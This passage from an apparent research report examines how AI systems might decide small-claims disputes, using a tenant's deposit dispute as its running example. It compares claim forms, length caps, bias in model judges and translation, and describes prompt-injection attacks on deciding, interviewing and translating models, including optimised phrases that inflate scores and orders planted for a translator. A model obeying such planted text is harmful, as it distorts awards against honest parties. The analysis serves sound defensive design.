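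The landlord's statement has almost no tone to remove. A neutral version might read:

> The landlord says he has deducted 850 euros from the deposit. The hallway wall was in good condition when the tenancy began. He found deep scratches along about two metres of it, and a painter charged 700 euros. The kitchen and bathroom were dirty, and cleaning cost 150 euros. He will return the remaining 350 euros.

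The figure of 850 euros still comes before any reason for it, and "remaining" still assumes that the landlord may keep the rest. A careful rewriter could write "he offers to return 350 euros", which would remove the assumption without changing his position. The condition of the wall still appears as fact, because the paraphrase attributes only the first sentence to him. Repeating "he states" in each sentence would fix that and might also weaken the effect of his certainty.

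The rewriter can't correct for the landlord's choice of facts. He doesn't mention when anyone last painted the wall, although old paint might reduce what he can fairly charge for new paint. The tenant doesn't mention it either, and a rewriter that added it would be making up evidence. Somebody has to ask the landlord.

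## Do claim forms and guided questions leave less room for manipulation?

A neutral rewriter can only work with what the parties chose to write. A claim form lets the operator ask for facts they might leave out, such as when the landlord last painted the wall. It also gives them fewer places to address the model, since a field that accepts only a date, a sum or one of five options cannot hold instructions or flattery. The remaining risk is mostly in free-text boxes and attachments.

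### What a field can carry

If a field has k permitted values, a party can use it to send at most

log₂ k

bits of information. Five options allow 2.3 bits. A whole number of euros from 0 to 1,200 allows 10.2, and any date in a three-year tenancy about 10.1. A box for 5,000 characters, each one of the 95 that an English keyboard can type, holds more than 32,000. An operator can run the deciding model on all five options and see what each does to the award. Nobody can do that for every text that fits in the box.

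Ordinary software on the operator's own server has to enforce the restriction, because a party can bypass a check in the web page by sending data straight to the server. Some fields that look narrow, such as names, street addresses, file names and the line after "Other", accept any text. The four-word phrases that Raina and colleagues found would fit in any of them. A model doesn't need the tenant's address to divide a deposit, so the service can leave fields like that out of the prompt.

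Disputants can still lie in a fixed field. The landlord can enter 900 euros for the painter as easily as 700, and the figure can still act as an anchor, though software can compare it with the invoice.

It also matters who fills in the form. If the tenant ticks a box herself, no model has to interpret her words first. But if a model fills in the form from her letter, an instruction in the letter can change the answers, as with the quarantined reader.

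### Forms already in use

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) handles small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, among other disputes. Claimants start with its Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous series of questions. The opening question on the CRT's *Small Claims* page is what the issue is about, with nine subjects to choose from and a tenth option for people who aren't sure. In an older walk-through from the Legal Education Foundation, a seller whose customer hasn't paid picks a payment problem from five options, then gets legal advice, followed by a draft letter to the buyer. If the seller files a claim, the answers carry over to the application, where the seller can change them.

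The questions follow a decision tree. According to CBABC's *What is the Solution Explorer*, lawyers volunteered their expertise for it. In these accounts, no language model reads the answers, so disputants have nothing to inject instructions into.

The claim itself relies much more on prose. On the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT)'s paper form, *Dispute Application* (2020), the applicant enters each sum and ticks whether a contract sets it. But the applicant can also use up to 5,000 characters to describe what led to the claim, and can attach more pages. A model that read these applications would take in nearly as much untrusted text as if the parties had written letters. At the CRT, people read them. According to the tribunal's *The CRT Process*, a case manager helps the parties look for an agreement, and a tribunal member decides the dispute if they can't reach one.

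England and Wales have two online services for money claims. According to the Law Society's *What's changing* (2025), claimants have had to use one of them for eligible claims since 28 July 2025. The newer service, Online Civil Money Claims, is for people without a solicitor and takes claims of up to £25,000, according to the advice site Advicenow. The claimant has to name a sum. A separate digital service covers damages with no fixed amount, but the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* says only registered legal professionals can use it. According to *Issue an online money claim as a legal professional*, lawyers who claim a fixed sum choose the type of case from drop-down menus and can list events in a timeline template. Software can check the dates in a timeline, but lawyers describe the events in free text.

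On eBay, a buyer reports a problem from the purchase record, which already lists the item, price, seller and dates, so neither side can misstate them. The buyer picks a reason, such as an item that never arrived or doesn't match its description, and can add comments and photographs. Colin Rule, who used to run eBay's dispute resolution, has said that the site handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software settled about 90 per cent of them without staff. Those figures are more than a decade old and do not cover buyers who gave up.

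Domain name complaints have set questions but mostly free-text answers. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, a trademark owner has to show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The owner argues each point in prose, so an instruction to an AI adjudicator could go under any of them. Human panellists decide the cases, and complainants win most of them, often with no response from the holder.

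The EU's platform for online shopping disputes closed on 20 July 2025. Consumers across the EU could fill in the same complaint form, but a dispute body could take the case only if the trader agreed. When EU lawmakers abolished the platform, they said dispute bodies were taking about 200 of its cases a year.

### Who finishes the form

Figures on completion are hard to interpret. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) says that people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and that a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal suggests that many of the other users resolved their disputes on their own. Some probably did, but others may have given up, and the tribunal can't distinguish the two groups because the tool is anonymous.

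The tribunal also surveys its users, and 83 per cent of respondents found the online services easy to use, or neither easy nor difficult. But only 4 per cent of those invited replied, and 94 per cent of respondents spoke English at home. The invitations went to people whose claims were already in the system, so the survey missed anyone who abandoned the form.

Respondents who never answer a claim are easier to count. If they miss the deadline, the tribunal generally assumes they are liable. Default and non-compliance decisions closed 22 per cent of small claims in that year, down from 39 per cent in 2018/19. In a monthly report on the Civil Resolution Tribunal's website in August 2026, they made up 190 of 548 closures, or 35 per cent, though a single month may be unusual. Some respondents fail to answer for reasons other than the form. The tribunal granted 73 of 83 requests to cancel such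 decisions in the year to March 2025, generally because the respondent had never received the notice.

A presentation by the courts service of England and Wales, on the Council of Europe's website, reports that 70 per cent of defendants in Online Civil Money Claims did not formally respond and that the digital completion rate was under 50 per cent. It also reports a positive user experience. Defendants often ignore money claims whether or not they are made online, and 93 per cent of civil judgments between April and June 2025 were default judgments. Frontier Economics' *Evaluation of HMCTS digital reform programme finds improvements for many* credits the wider digital reform with helping to shorten cases across civil, family and tribunal services combined. None of these findings compares a form with an open statement in similar cases, so they cannot show whether the form changed who won.

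### When a model asks the questions

A model can also interview the party in a chat and fill in the form from the answers. It can follow up on unexpected answers, which a fixed form cannot. If the tenant mentioned the council, the model could ask when she complained and when the landlord came to inspect.

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system of this kind for pre-mediation, the private conversation that a mediator has with each side before they meet. It uses GPT-4o in four roles:

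1. An interviewer takes the party through eight phases, including preferences, trade-offs, the other side's view and how the party handles conflict.
2. A predictor scores the party from 1 to 5 on 11 points, such as frustration and the importance of quiet hours.
3. A critic approves or rejects each of the interviewer's messages before the party sees it.
4. A summariser writes a one-page report for a human mediator.

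Students played one of three roommates who disagreed about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked to the system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to professional mediators. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose in both groups, but the samples were too small to rule out a real difference between them. The system was better than the mediators at inferring the participants' preferences, with a root-mean-square error of 0.61 against 0.95, where

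RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²]

so a large miss counts for more than several small ones.

The interviewing system is also where a dishonest party would attack. In the prompts that Bergen and Kraus publish, the party's latest message goes to the predictor word for word, inside quotation marks, and the summariser works from the whole transcript. Neither prompt warns the model that the party's words may contain instructions, and the critic reviews only what the interviewer writes. A party could therefore plant an instruction to change their own scores or the report the mediator reads. The students had little reason to try this, and Bergen and Kraus did not test the system against anyone who did.

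A chat also gives an attacker more chances than a form does, because they see a reply to each message and can adjust the next one. Ten minutes of chat might allow a dozen attempts, about as many as the automated search by Nasr and colleagues typically needed to succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, that search had a score to guide it, which a party in a chat would not have.

Like isolated readers, the design limits the damage by keeping the parties apart, so no interview includes any information about the other roommates. Bergen and Kraus chose this arrangement because human mediators work that way and it lets the system talk to everyone at once. Separate interviews don't stop a roommate from exaggerating how much quiet hours matter to get a bigger concession for giving way on them.

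The interviewer can also change the position it is recording. In the first study, 36.6 per cent of its messages affirmed what the party had said, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. Afterwards, its participants rated the three issues an average of 0.20 points more important than before, while those who had talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus then told the interviewer to affirm less and challenge vague answers, and with 22 new students its share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent.

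In a dispute about facts, challenging vague answers can do harm. The tenant's "I'm not sure" is vague, but it is the most accurate thing she can say about the wall. An interviewer that kept pressing her for a firm answer could get a confession or denial she didn't mean.

The interview also has a fixed list of topics. The critic rejects a message that would end the conversation before it has covered chores, guests and quiet hours, and the report ranks those three. A roommate whose main complaint was unpaid rent could mention it, but the report's template has no heading for it.

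What the summary keeps can affect the decision. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated Chinese civil trials in which a model summarized the earlier stages for the later ones. When they replaced only that model with each of two smaller ones, the final judgments' average score fell from 5.47 to 5.07 and 5.00. Scores fell most on who was liable, the amounts and the overall conclusion, which are also central to a deposit dispute. The test used only 30 cases, and the summaries came from the middle of a trial instead of an intake interview. The model that scored the judgments, Kimi-K2.5, had also written the original summaries, so it may have favoured judgments based on its own text.

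An operator can reduce the risk by limiting the interviewer to proposing values for the form, checking those values with ordinary software, and showing the party the completed form. An instruction can still push the interviewer towards a false value that passes the check.

### The deposit dispute as a form

Both parties could answer the same questions:

| Question | Type of answer | Tenant | Landlord |
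|---|---|---|---|
| How much was the deposit? | Sum | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| How much should the tenant get back? | Sum | 1,200 | 350 |
| Did the tenant mark the hallway wall? | Yes, no, not sure | Not sure | Yes |
| Did the wall have marks at the start? | Yes, no, not sure | Yes | No |
| Was the flat clean at the end? | Yes, no, not sure | Yes | No |
| What did the repair and cleaning cost? | Two sums, with invoices | Not sure | 700 and 150 |
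| Did you both sign an inventory at the start? | Yes or no, with a copy | Not in her statement | Not in his statement |
| When did someone last paint the wall? | Date or not sure | Not in her statement | Not in his statement |

The table shows where the two disagree. Its last two questions ask for evidence that could settle the argument about the wall and that neither party had mentioned. The answer "Not sure" also records the tenant's doubt better than the neutral paraphrase did, although the table omits "a bit" and the sofa.

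The form has no field for her complaint to the council. A question about inspections would capture the landlord's three-year absence, but not the complaint, which suggests his motive. There is also no field for her difficulty with next month's rent. The CRT's 2020 form comes close by asking whether the applicant might lose a job or become homeless because of the dispute. The tribunal does not show the answer to the other side.

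An operator could add a question about past complaints, but other cases will depend on other unusual facts. Suppose the form leaves out 30 kinds of fact, each of which matters in 2 per cent of disputes. If they occur independently, at least one will matter in about 45 per cent of disputes (1 − 0.98³⁰). Adding 30 questions to cover them would burden every disputant, even though each question would rarely be relevant.

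A box for "anything else we should know" gives the parties a place for facts that don't fit the fields, but it also lets free text back in. The operator can then concentrate its labels, detectors and human review on that box and the attachments. It should also check whether the model gives less weight to what is in the box, by entering the same fact in a fixed field in one run and in the box in another, and comparing the awards. If the model does, the form would favour the landlord, since almost everything in his statement fits the fields.

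### Wrong categories and leading questions

A menu can force people to classify their problem before they know what the categories mean. In the year to March 2025, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) refused 207 applications, 3 per cent of the total, because they fell outside its remit. A tenant could easily make this mistake, because the CRT's Solution Explorer lists "Housing and roommates" as a subject, but a tenant's dispute with a landlord goes to the Residential Tenancy Branch, which has its own application, as TRAC (2025), a tenants' advice service, explains. The mistake can be serious when the legal time limit, usually two years, is close to running out. According to the CRT's *Forms* page, time keeps running until the claimant has submitted the application and paid the fee.

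A form that accepts only a known sum makes claimants state an amount even when they may not be able to value their losses. A tenant who thinks she owes something for the wall, but not 700 euros, has to pick a number, and that number may then anchor the decision.

The wording of a question can mislead too. In the Legal Education Foundation's walk-through, the seller had to say whether the buyer had "started bankruptcy proceedings". Few sellers would know, and some might think it meant that the buyer was trying to bankrupt them. Darin Thompson, a government lawyer who worked on the system, agreed that the wording could be clearer.

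Questions can also suggest their answers. In 1974 Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was a little over 40 miles an hour for "smashed into" and about 32 for "contacted". A deposit form that asked the tenant "How much damage did you cause?" would presuppose her liability. That assumption is harder to spot than one in the landlord's statement, because the question comes from the operator, whom both sides expect to be neutral.

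### People without a lawyer

Forms help people who don't know what a tribunal needs from them. A letting agent who knows that an inventory matters has an advantage over a tenant who doesn't, and a form that asks about the inventory removes that advantage. The CRT lets people save an online application and finish it later, and lets a helper fill out forms. It also provides free telephone interpretation and tests new tools with community legal advocates.

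Filling in a form still takes reading and writing. The CRT's 2020 form has a box for difficulty reading and writing, but the box is on the third of ten pages. After a British Columbia tenant applies to the Residential Tenancy Branch and receives the hearing documents, she has three days to serve them on the landlord and two more to file proof that she did, according to TRAC. A guided interview by voice could help people who speak more easily than they write. Bergen and Kraus's system has optional voice input, though this brings the transcription errors described earlier.

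The English courts service found no evidence that outcomes differed across protected characteristics, which in British law include age, race and disability but not low literacy. The comparison also leaves out people who never managed to file a claim.

Some people who struggle with online forms can use a paper route. The government's guidance *Make a court claim for money* gives a telephone number for people who have no internet access or don't feel confident using it, and a form to send by post. When an unrepresented defendant answers an online claim by post, the whole case moves offline, according to *Manage an online money claim as a legal professional*. A dispute service that uses a model could instead have a clerk enter the letter's facts in the same form and read them back to the party over the telephone. This takes staff time, but it keeps the letter's wording away from the model, and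 the clerk can ask about anything the form has no field for.

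## Do length limits and equal formats help?

Even a well-designed claim form needs a free-text box, and the operator can limit its length. A limit leaves a party less room to insert an optimised string or repeat the same point. If the deciding model favours longer texts, a limit should also reduce the advantage of writing more.

The first benefit is modest, because attacks can be short enough to fit within any limit that leaves room for a claim. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) built the four-word phrases mentioned earlier one word at a time, always adding the word that raised a small model's scores most. Longer phrases worked better on that model, but four words already raised its average score for a set of summaries from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5. The shorter phrases sometimes had more effect on GPT-3.5. Al Masoud and colleagues describe model judges that accepted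 wrong answers because of something as small as a punctuation mark.

A length cap stops a party from overwhelming the other side's case with thousands of words and lets a person read every statement in full. Keeping statements under about 350 words also avoids the extra false alarms that detectors raise when they split a long text into pieces.

### Do model judges still favour longer texts?

According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a 2023 study found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. When GPT-4 judged answers of similar quality, it also preferred longer ones. Later work attributed much of this preference to the extra information in longer answers, which suggests that a length limit removes some useful content along with the bias toward length.

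Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a writer could exploit the preference for longer answers. A GPT-4 model compared a chatbot's ordinary answers with answers the same chatbot gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9 per cent of their comparisons, and the detailed answers won 64.3 per cent.

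The evidence on newer models conflicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair had the same content, but one was about 2.8 times as long. Soumik scored each judge by taking the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer and subtracting the share in which it chose the shorter one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, on a standard set of chatbot answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict.

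| Judge | Preference for padded text (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for formatted text (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | +0.68 |

Since the models are the same, the disagreement must come from the method. Norman and colleagues used real answers, which can differ in quality as well as length, so their correlation mixes the two. Soumik kept the content constant, which better tests whether padding helps a party. But he used only 50 pairs, and he writes in a summary that all five judges preferred the shorter text, which contradicts his own figures. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt with the models' reasoning switched off, and they warn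 against concluding that the bias has gone.

Some models now prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Four picked the correct solution 75 to 85 per cent of the time when it was concise, but only 56 to 71 per cent when it was wordy. An operator therefore has to test its own model with padded and unpadded versions of the same statement before assuming that a length limit will make the outcome fairer.

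### Correcting a score for length

Instead of limiting length, an operator can estimate its effect and subtract it. Dubois and colleagues fitted this formula to the verdicts of their judge:

P(judge prefers the chatbot's answer) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + Q)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. M is how much better the chatbot is than the baseline it competes with, and Q adjusts for the difficulty of the question. d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so going from 3,000 extra words to 4,000 adds very little. φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The corrected win rate is the average of logistic(M + Q) over all the questions, with the length term set to zero.

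Suppose two chatbots are equally good, so M and Q are both zero. If φ is 0.8 and one chatbot's answers are one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The longer answers then win 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the length term. In the real data, the correction raised the win rate of concise answers from 22.9 to 41.9 per cent and lowered that of detailed answers from 64.3 to 51.6 per cent. It also brought the ranking of chatbots closer to one based on human votes.

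A chatbot's developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting short the answers that the chatbot does badly on, so that the formula attributes the losses to length and compensates for them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a small penalty on φ, which makes the formula attribute poor results to the chatbot before it attributes them to length.

The method suits leaderboards better than disputes because it had 805 questions for each chatbot, whereas a tenant files one statement. An operator could estimate a single φ from thousands of past disputes, but a party may write at length because the case is complicated, and the correction would then penalise them for explaining it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also notes that the estimate can be wrong if a chatbot's answers are all about the same length. Similarly, if landlords nearly always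 write briefly and tenants at length, the formula cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of being a tenant.

### The same format for both sides

Formatting swayed Soumik's judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human readers chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. A landlord who pastes in a neatly formatted statement from a chatbot could gain an advantage without adding any facts. Removing all formatting from both statements is easy and loses little, unless a party has put figures in a table.

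An operator can go further and give both sides the same headings in the same order. In the deposit dispute, these might be the wall at the start of the tenancy, the damage, the cost of repair, and the cleaning. Under the first heading, the model would read both the tenant's claim that the wall already had marks and the landlord's claim that it was in good condition, then record a finding before moving to the next heading. This makes it harder for a polished passage on cleaning to influence the finding on the wall. As with a form, a fact that fits no heading, such as the tenant's complaint to the council, may get lost.

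There seems to be no published test of issue-by-issue comparison in disputes. The closest evidence comes from Soumik's test of a combined method, in which an AI judge scored each answer on five criteria, reasoned step by step, and then repeated this with the answers in reverse order. The method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5.

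The choice of criteria can also bias the result. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which small edits to a judge's written criteria reduced its accuracy on the target questions by up to 27.9 per cent, although it still did well on the usual benchmark. Independent evaluators rated the biased criteria higher than the originals. If a letting agency pays for the service, tenants should be able to see the headings and criteria.

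### Running both orders

Somebody's statement has to come first in the prompt, and the order alone can change the outcome, as Suttle and Lillis found. The usual remedy is to run the case in both orders and average. Raina and colleagues give the formula

p = ½ [F(T, L) + (1 − F(L, T))]

where F is the probability that the model sides with the party it reads first, T is the tenant and L the landlord. Suppose the model favours the tenant with a probability of 0.70 when her statement comes first, and the landlord with 0.60 when his does. Then p is ½ × (0.70 + 0.40), or 0.55. If coming first adds 0.15 for either party, the average removes that advantage exactly.

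Averaging can also hide how much the award depends on the order. If the tenant gets 700 euros in one order and 500 in the other, an award of 600 looks reasonable, but the gap is nearly a quarter of the sum in dispute. Soumik's method records a tie whenever the two runs disagree. A dispute service can't always declare a tie, so it would need a person to review the cases with large gaps.

Running a test several times in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, but one position won about 69 per cent of the time. Among newer models, the bias ranged from 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

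The operator should also put both statements in the same prompt. In Suttle and Lillis's tests with one-sided arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11 per cent of the time when the prompt contained only the opposing argument, but 55 per cent of the time when it also contained the model's first decision. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often when its first one was included. A service that drafts an award from one statement and revises it after reading the other could therefore favour the party it reads first or the one it reads second, depending on the model.

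### Judging one text or comparing two

Optimised phrases have much less effect on a judge that compares two texts than on one that scores a single text. Even with phrases built to win comparisons, Raina and colleagues raised the altered text's chance of winning only from 50 to at most 57 per cent. They suggest that it is easier for a phrase to inflate one score than to beat every possible rival text. The models were small and are now old, and the researchers did not try the comparison phrases on larger ones.

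Ordinary persuasive writing swayed AI judges more when they compared answers directly than when they scored each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers, noted which one the judge preferred, and had a model rewrite the loser to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer won about 35 per cent of the time when the judge compared the two, but only 9 per cent of the time when it scored each separately. When the answers were equally good, separate scores tied at least 85 per cent of the time, while direct comparisons almost never tied. A judge that has to pick a winner between answers of similar quality seems to rely on tone and length. All four judges were open models from 2024 or earlier, and some rewrites may have been real improvements.

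In a dispute, comparing the submissions should therefore protect better against planted strings, while scoring them separately should protect better against a fluent opponent. The 35 per cent figure may overstate the risk from a fluent opponent, because the model doesn't have to pick a winner and can award any amount between 350 and 1,200 euros. An operator could run both methods and have a person check the cases where they disagree.

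Many respondents never answer a claim, so the model often has only one text to read and nothing to compare it with. The short phrases work best in these cases. The service could handle them by relying on ordinary software and a clerk to check the sum claimed against the documents.

### Word limits already in use

US federal appeals courts limit a main brief to 13,000 words and a reply to 6,500 under Rule 32 of their procedural rules, though some courts allow more. The count excludes the tables of contents and citations. The limit on main briefs was 14,000 words until 2016. In 2015 Sisk and Heise studied civil appeals in one of these courts and found that appellants who filed longer briefs won more often. They doubted that length itself was the cause, since stronger or more complex appeals may need more words.

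For domain-name disputes, the World Intellectual Property Organization, the best-known provider, allows 5,000 words each for the complaint and the response, with evidence attached separately. The trademark owner has to prove three points and the domain holder needs to defeat only one, so the equal limit is tighter for the owner. Owners' high success rate is weak evidence of the limit's effect, because many holders never respond.

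Money Claim Online, the older of the two English services for money claims, has a much tighter limit of 1,080 characters, a little over 200 words, for the details of the claim. Claimants who need more space can send fuller details separately, so the extra text is still submitted.

Researchers do not appear to have compared similar cases with and without a limit in any of these systems, so how limits affect parties, particularly those without a lawyer, is mostly guesswork.

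### A cap on the deposit statements

The tenant's statement has 118 words and the landlord's has 84. Suppose the software cuts both off at 60 words. Hers would end with "And isn't it funny that he never came to look". It would keep the admission about the wall and the sarcasm but lose the three years without a visit, the council and the rent. His would end with "The kitchen and bathroom were dirty", and he would lose almost nothing, because the cleaning invoice is attached and the 350 euros follow from his earlier figures. With a 40-word limit, hers would end with "I'm not sure, but", which would keep the admission and remove her mention of the earlier marks on the wall.

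A cap of 90 words would leave his statement whole and cut hers off at "I lost my". Soumik found that judges chose a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88 per cent of the time, so a truncated statement may also be judged less favourably because it looks unfinished.

The form should instead show a running count and refuse to submit a statement that is too long. A practised writer could then fit most of the tenant's case into 56 words:

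> I want my full 1,200 euro deposit back. I cleaned the whole flat. I may have scuffed the hallway wall slightly, I'm not sure, but it had marks when I moved in. The landlord never inspected in three years until I complained to the council about damp. I can't pay next month's rent without this money.

To fit a length limit, someone who finds writing hard might keep the details about the job and the sister and cut the ones about the marks. A letting agent who writes such statements every week would not make that mistake.

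An equal cap can hurt the landlord too. If the law requires him to justify his deductions, he has to prove the wall's earlier condition, the damage, its cause and the cost of repair, while the tenant only needs to cast doubt on one of them. A separate word limit for each issue, with more words on request for the party who has to prove it, would suit these unequal tasks better than a single limit for the whole submission.

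The length limit doesn't cover attachments. The landlord has two invoices and four photographs, and he could add a covering letter of any length, while the tenant has only her own account. The service could count covering letters towards the limit but exempt evidence such as invoices, photographs and messages written at the time. A clerk or a separate model would need to tell them apart, and the service should let the party object to a mistake.

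## What does translating every submission into one language change?

A word limit lets one party say more than the other when they write in different languages. If the tenant writes in Turkish, she needs only two words, "çizmiş olabilirim", for "I may have scuffed", so she can fit more into 60 words than an English-speaking landlord can. A service can avoid this by translating every submission into one pivot language, usually English, before the deciding model reads it.

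Operators have two stronger reasons to translate. Models judge better in some languages than in others, and the same is true of how well they resist attacks. Translation also rewords the text, so it may break an attack, as paraphrasing can. But it puts another model between a party and the decision, and that model's mistakes harm whoever doesn't write in the pivot language.

### Do models judge equally well in every language?

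In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) asked four models to pick which answer in each of 419 pairs better followed an instruction. The models judged each pair in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two, and one of the four had done the translations. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8 per cent in English to 72.8 in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 90.5 to 87.8. Switching languages changed between 10.7 and 14.4 per cent of verdicts, though some of those changes may come from bad translations, since the check on them was mechanical.

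Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how consistently five models judged across 25 languages, using Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The average kappa was about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If half of all verdicts were "pass" and half "fail", the same text would get the same verdict in two languages 65 per cent of the time. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, which have little training text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training data directly improved it.

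Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that seven judges, including GPT-5.1, did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. In *LEXam* (2025), four models marked law exam answers in English and German, and their scores followed the experts' closely in both. Translating a German statement therefore has less potential benefit than translating a Yoruba one.

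Translating a question before a model answers it has had mixed results in tests. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found that translation helped most models with general knowledge, but that for questions tied to one language's culture, they usually did better with the original wording. A deposit dispute involves both kinds of question, because dividing 850 euros is the same in any language but the meaning of a phrase in a lease is not. *SoT* (2025) reports that the benefit also depends on the quality of the translation, which tends to be poor in the languages where models most need help.

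A model can also read a submission in its original language and reason about it in English. *Language Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning in English raised scores on a general knowledge test by 13.6 points in Swahili, 6.8 in Japanese and 2.9 in Chinese, compared with reasoning in the question's own language. Reasoning this way avoids a separate translation step, but leaves no English version of the submission for the other side to check.

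### Do models resist attacks equally well in every language?

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79 per cent of them when the attacker could try several such languages, and with under 1 per cent in English. Some newer models have closed this gap. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks on Qwen-27B succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time in Albanian, Bengali and Chinese. Attacks on Olmo-32B succeeded 3 per cent of the time in Chinese but about 25 per cent in Albanian and Bengali.

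Those tests used harmful requests from a user rather than instructions planted in evidence. Filters for planted instructions can also be uneven across languages. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that its filter missed 25.1 per cent of English injections and 73.5 per cent of Brazilian Portuguese ones, partly because the filter's patterns did not cover Portuguese. Translating a Portuguese statement first would let the service use its English filter, though the study did not test this.

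An attacker who can choose the language also does better than one limited to a single language, as *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found with harmful tasks for AI agents. A service that accepts statements in 20 languages and reads them all in the original gives a dishonest party that choice.

Translation can help an attacker too. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) suggests that models may seem safe in low-resource languages partly because they write those languages badly. Attacks succeeded much more often when models had to answer Punjabi requests in English. Similarly, a model that misunderstands an order in Punjabi might follow it after a good translation. In Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, translating English attack texts into four languages weakened 74 per cent of them, including most of the strongest, but strengthened some weak ones, especially in Chinese.

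### What translation removes and what it keeps

A translator writes a new sentence, so zero-width characters, look-alike letters, unusual token splits and most strings that a program found by trial and error rarely survive. But translators usually copy names, reference numbers and words they don't recognise, so a short string may pass through as if it were a name.

A plainly worded instruction survives translation because a correct translation keeps its meaning. *AdvBDGen* (2024) describes trigger phrases, planted to change a model's behaviour, that survived translation into French, Russian or Spanish and back. *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) proposes the same round trip as a defence, but its experiments used only Google Translate and measured the harm to honest text only on school maths problems.

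Translation also keeps more of a submission's persuasive effect than a neutral paraphrase does. An operator can tell a paraphrasing model to drop flattery and sarcasm, but a good translation keeps them. The tenant's "isn't it funny" should still be sarcastic in English, and the landlord's 850 euros should still come before his reasons.

### Attacking the translator

A party can aim an instruction at the translating model instead of the deciding model. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave translation systems questions to translate, preceded by an order to answer them instead. General-purpose language models answered 46 per cent of the time, language models specialised in translation 26 per cent and commercial online services 14 per cent. Without the attack, the rate was 6 or 7 per cent for each group.

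The online services' advantage shrank when the attack imitated the end of one task and the start of another. In those attacks they answered 32 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the general models. They were also more vulnerable to attacks in English when translating from Czech or Japanese, so a service should look for passages in an unexpected language. These systems date from 2024, and newer models may be more resistant.

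A hijacked translator is harder to notice than a hijacked paraphraser because the clerk may not be able to read the Turkish original. The translator could turn the tenant's account into a confession, or leave out half of a landlord's threatening message, and the English would still look normal.

### One sentence of the tenant's admission

In Turkish, the tenant might write about the wall like this:

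> Kanepeyi taşırken koridor duvarını biraz çizmiş olabilirim, emin değilim, ama taşındığımda duvarda zaten izler vardı.

A careless translation could read, "I scratched the hallway wall a bit when I moved the sofa, I'm not sure, but there were already marks on the wall when I moved."

| Turkish | Meaning | Careless translation | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| çizmiş olabilirim | I may have scuffed or scratched | "I scratched" | "May have" becomes "did", and the verb is now the landlord's own word |
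| emin değilim | I'm not sure | "I'm not sure" | It stays, but it is no longer clear what she doubts |
| taşındığımda | When I moved in (or out) | "when I moved" | The marks might date from the end of the tenancy |

The tenant's hedge is in one word, "olabilirim" ("I may have"). If the translation drops it, the landlord hardly needs his photographs to show that she caused the damage, and 700 euros may depend on that.

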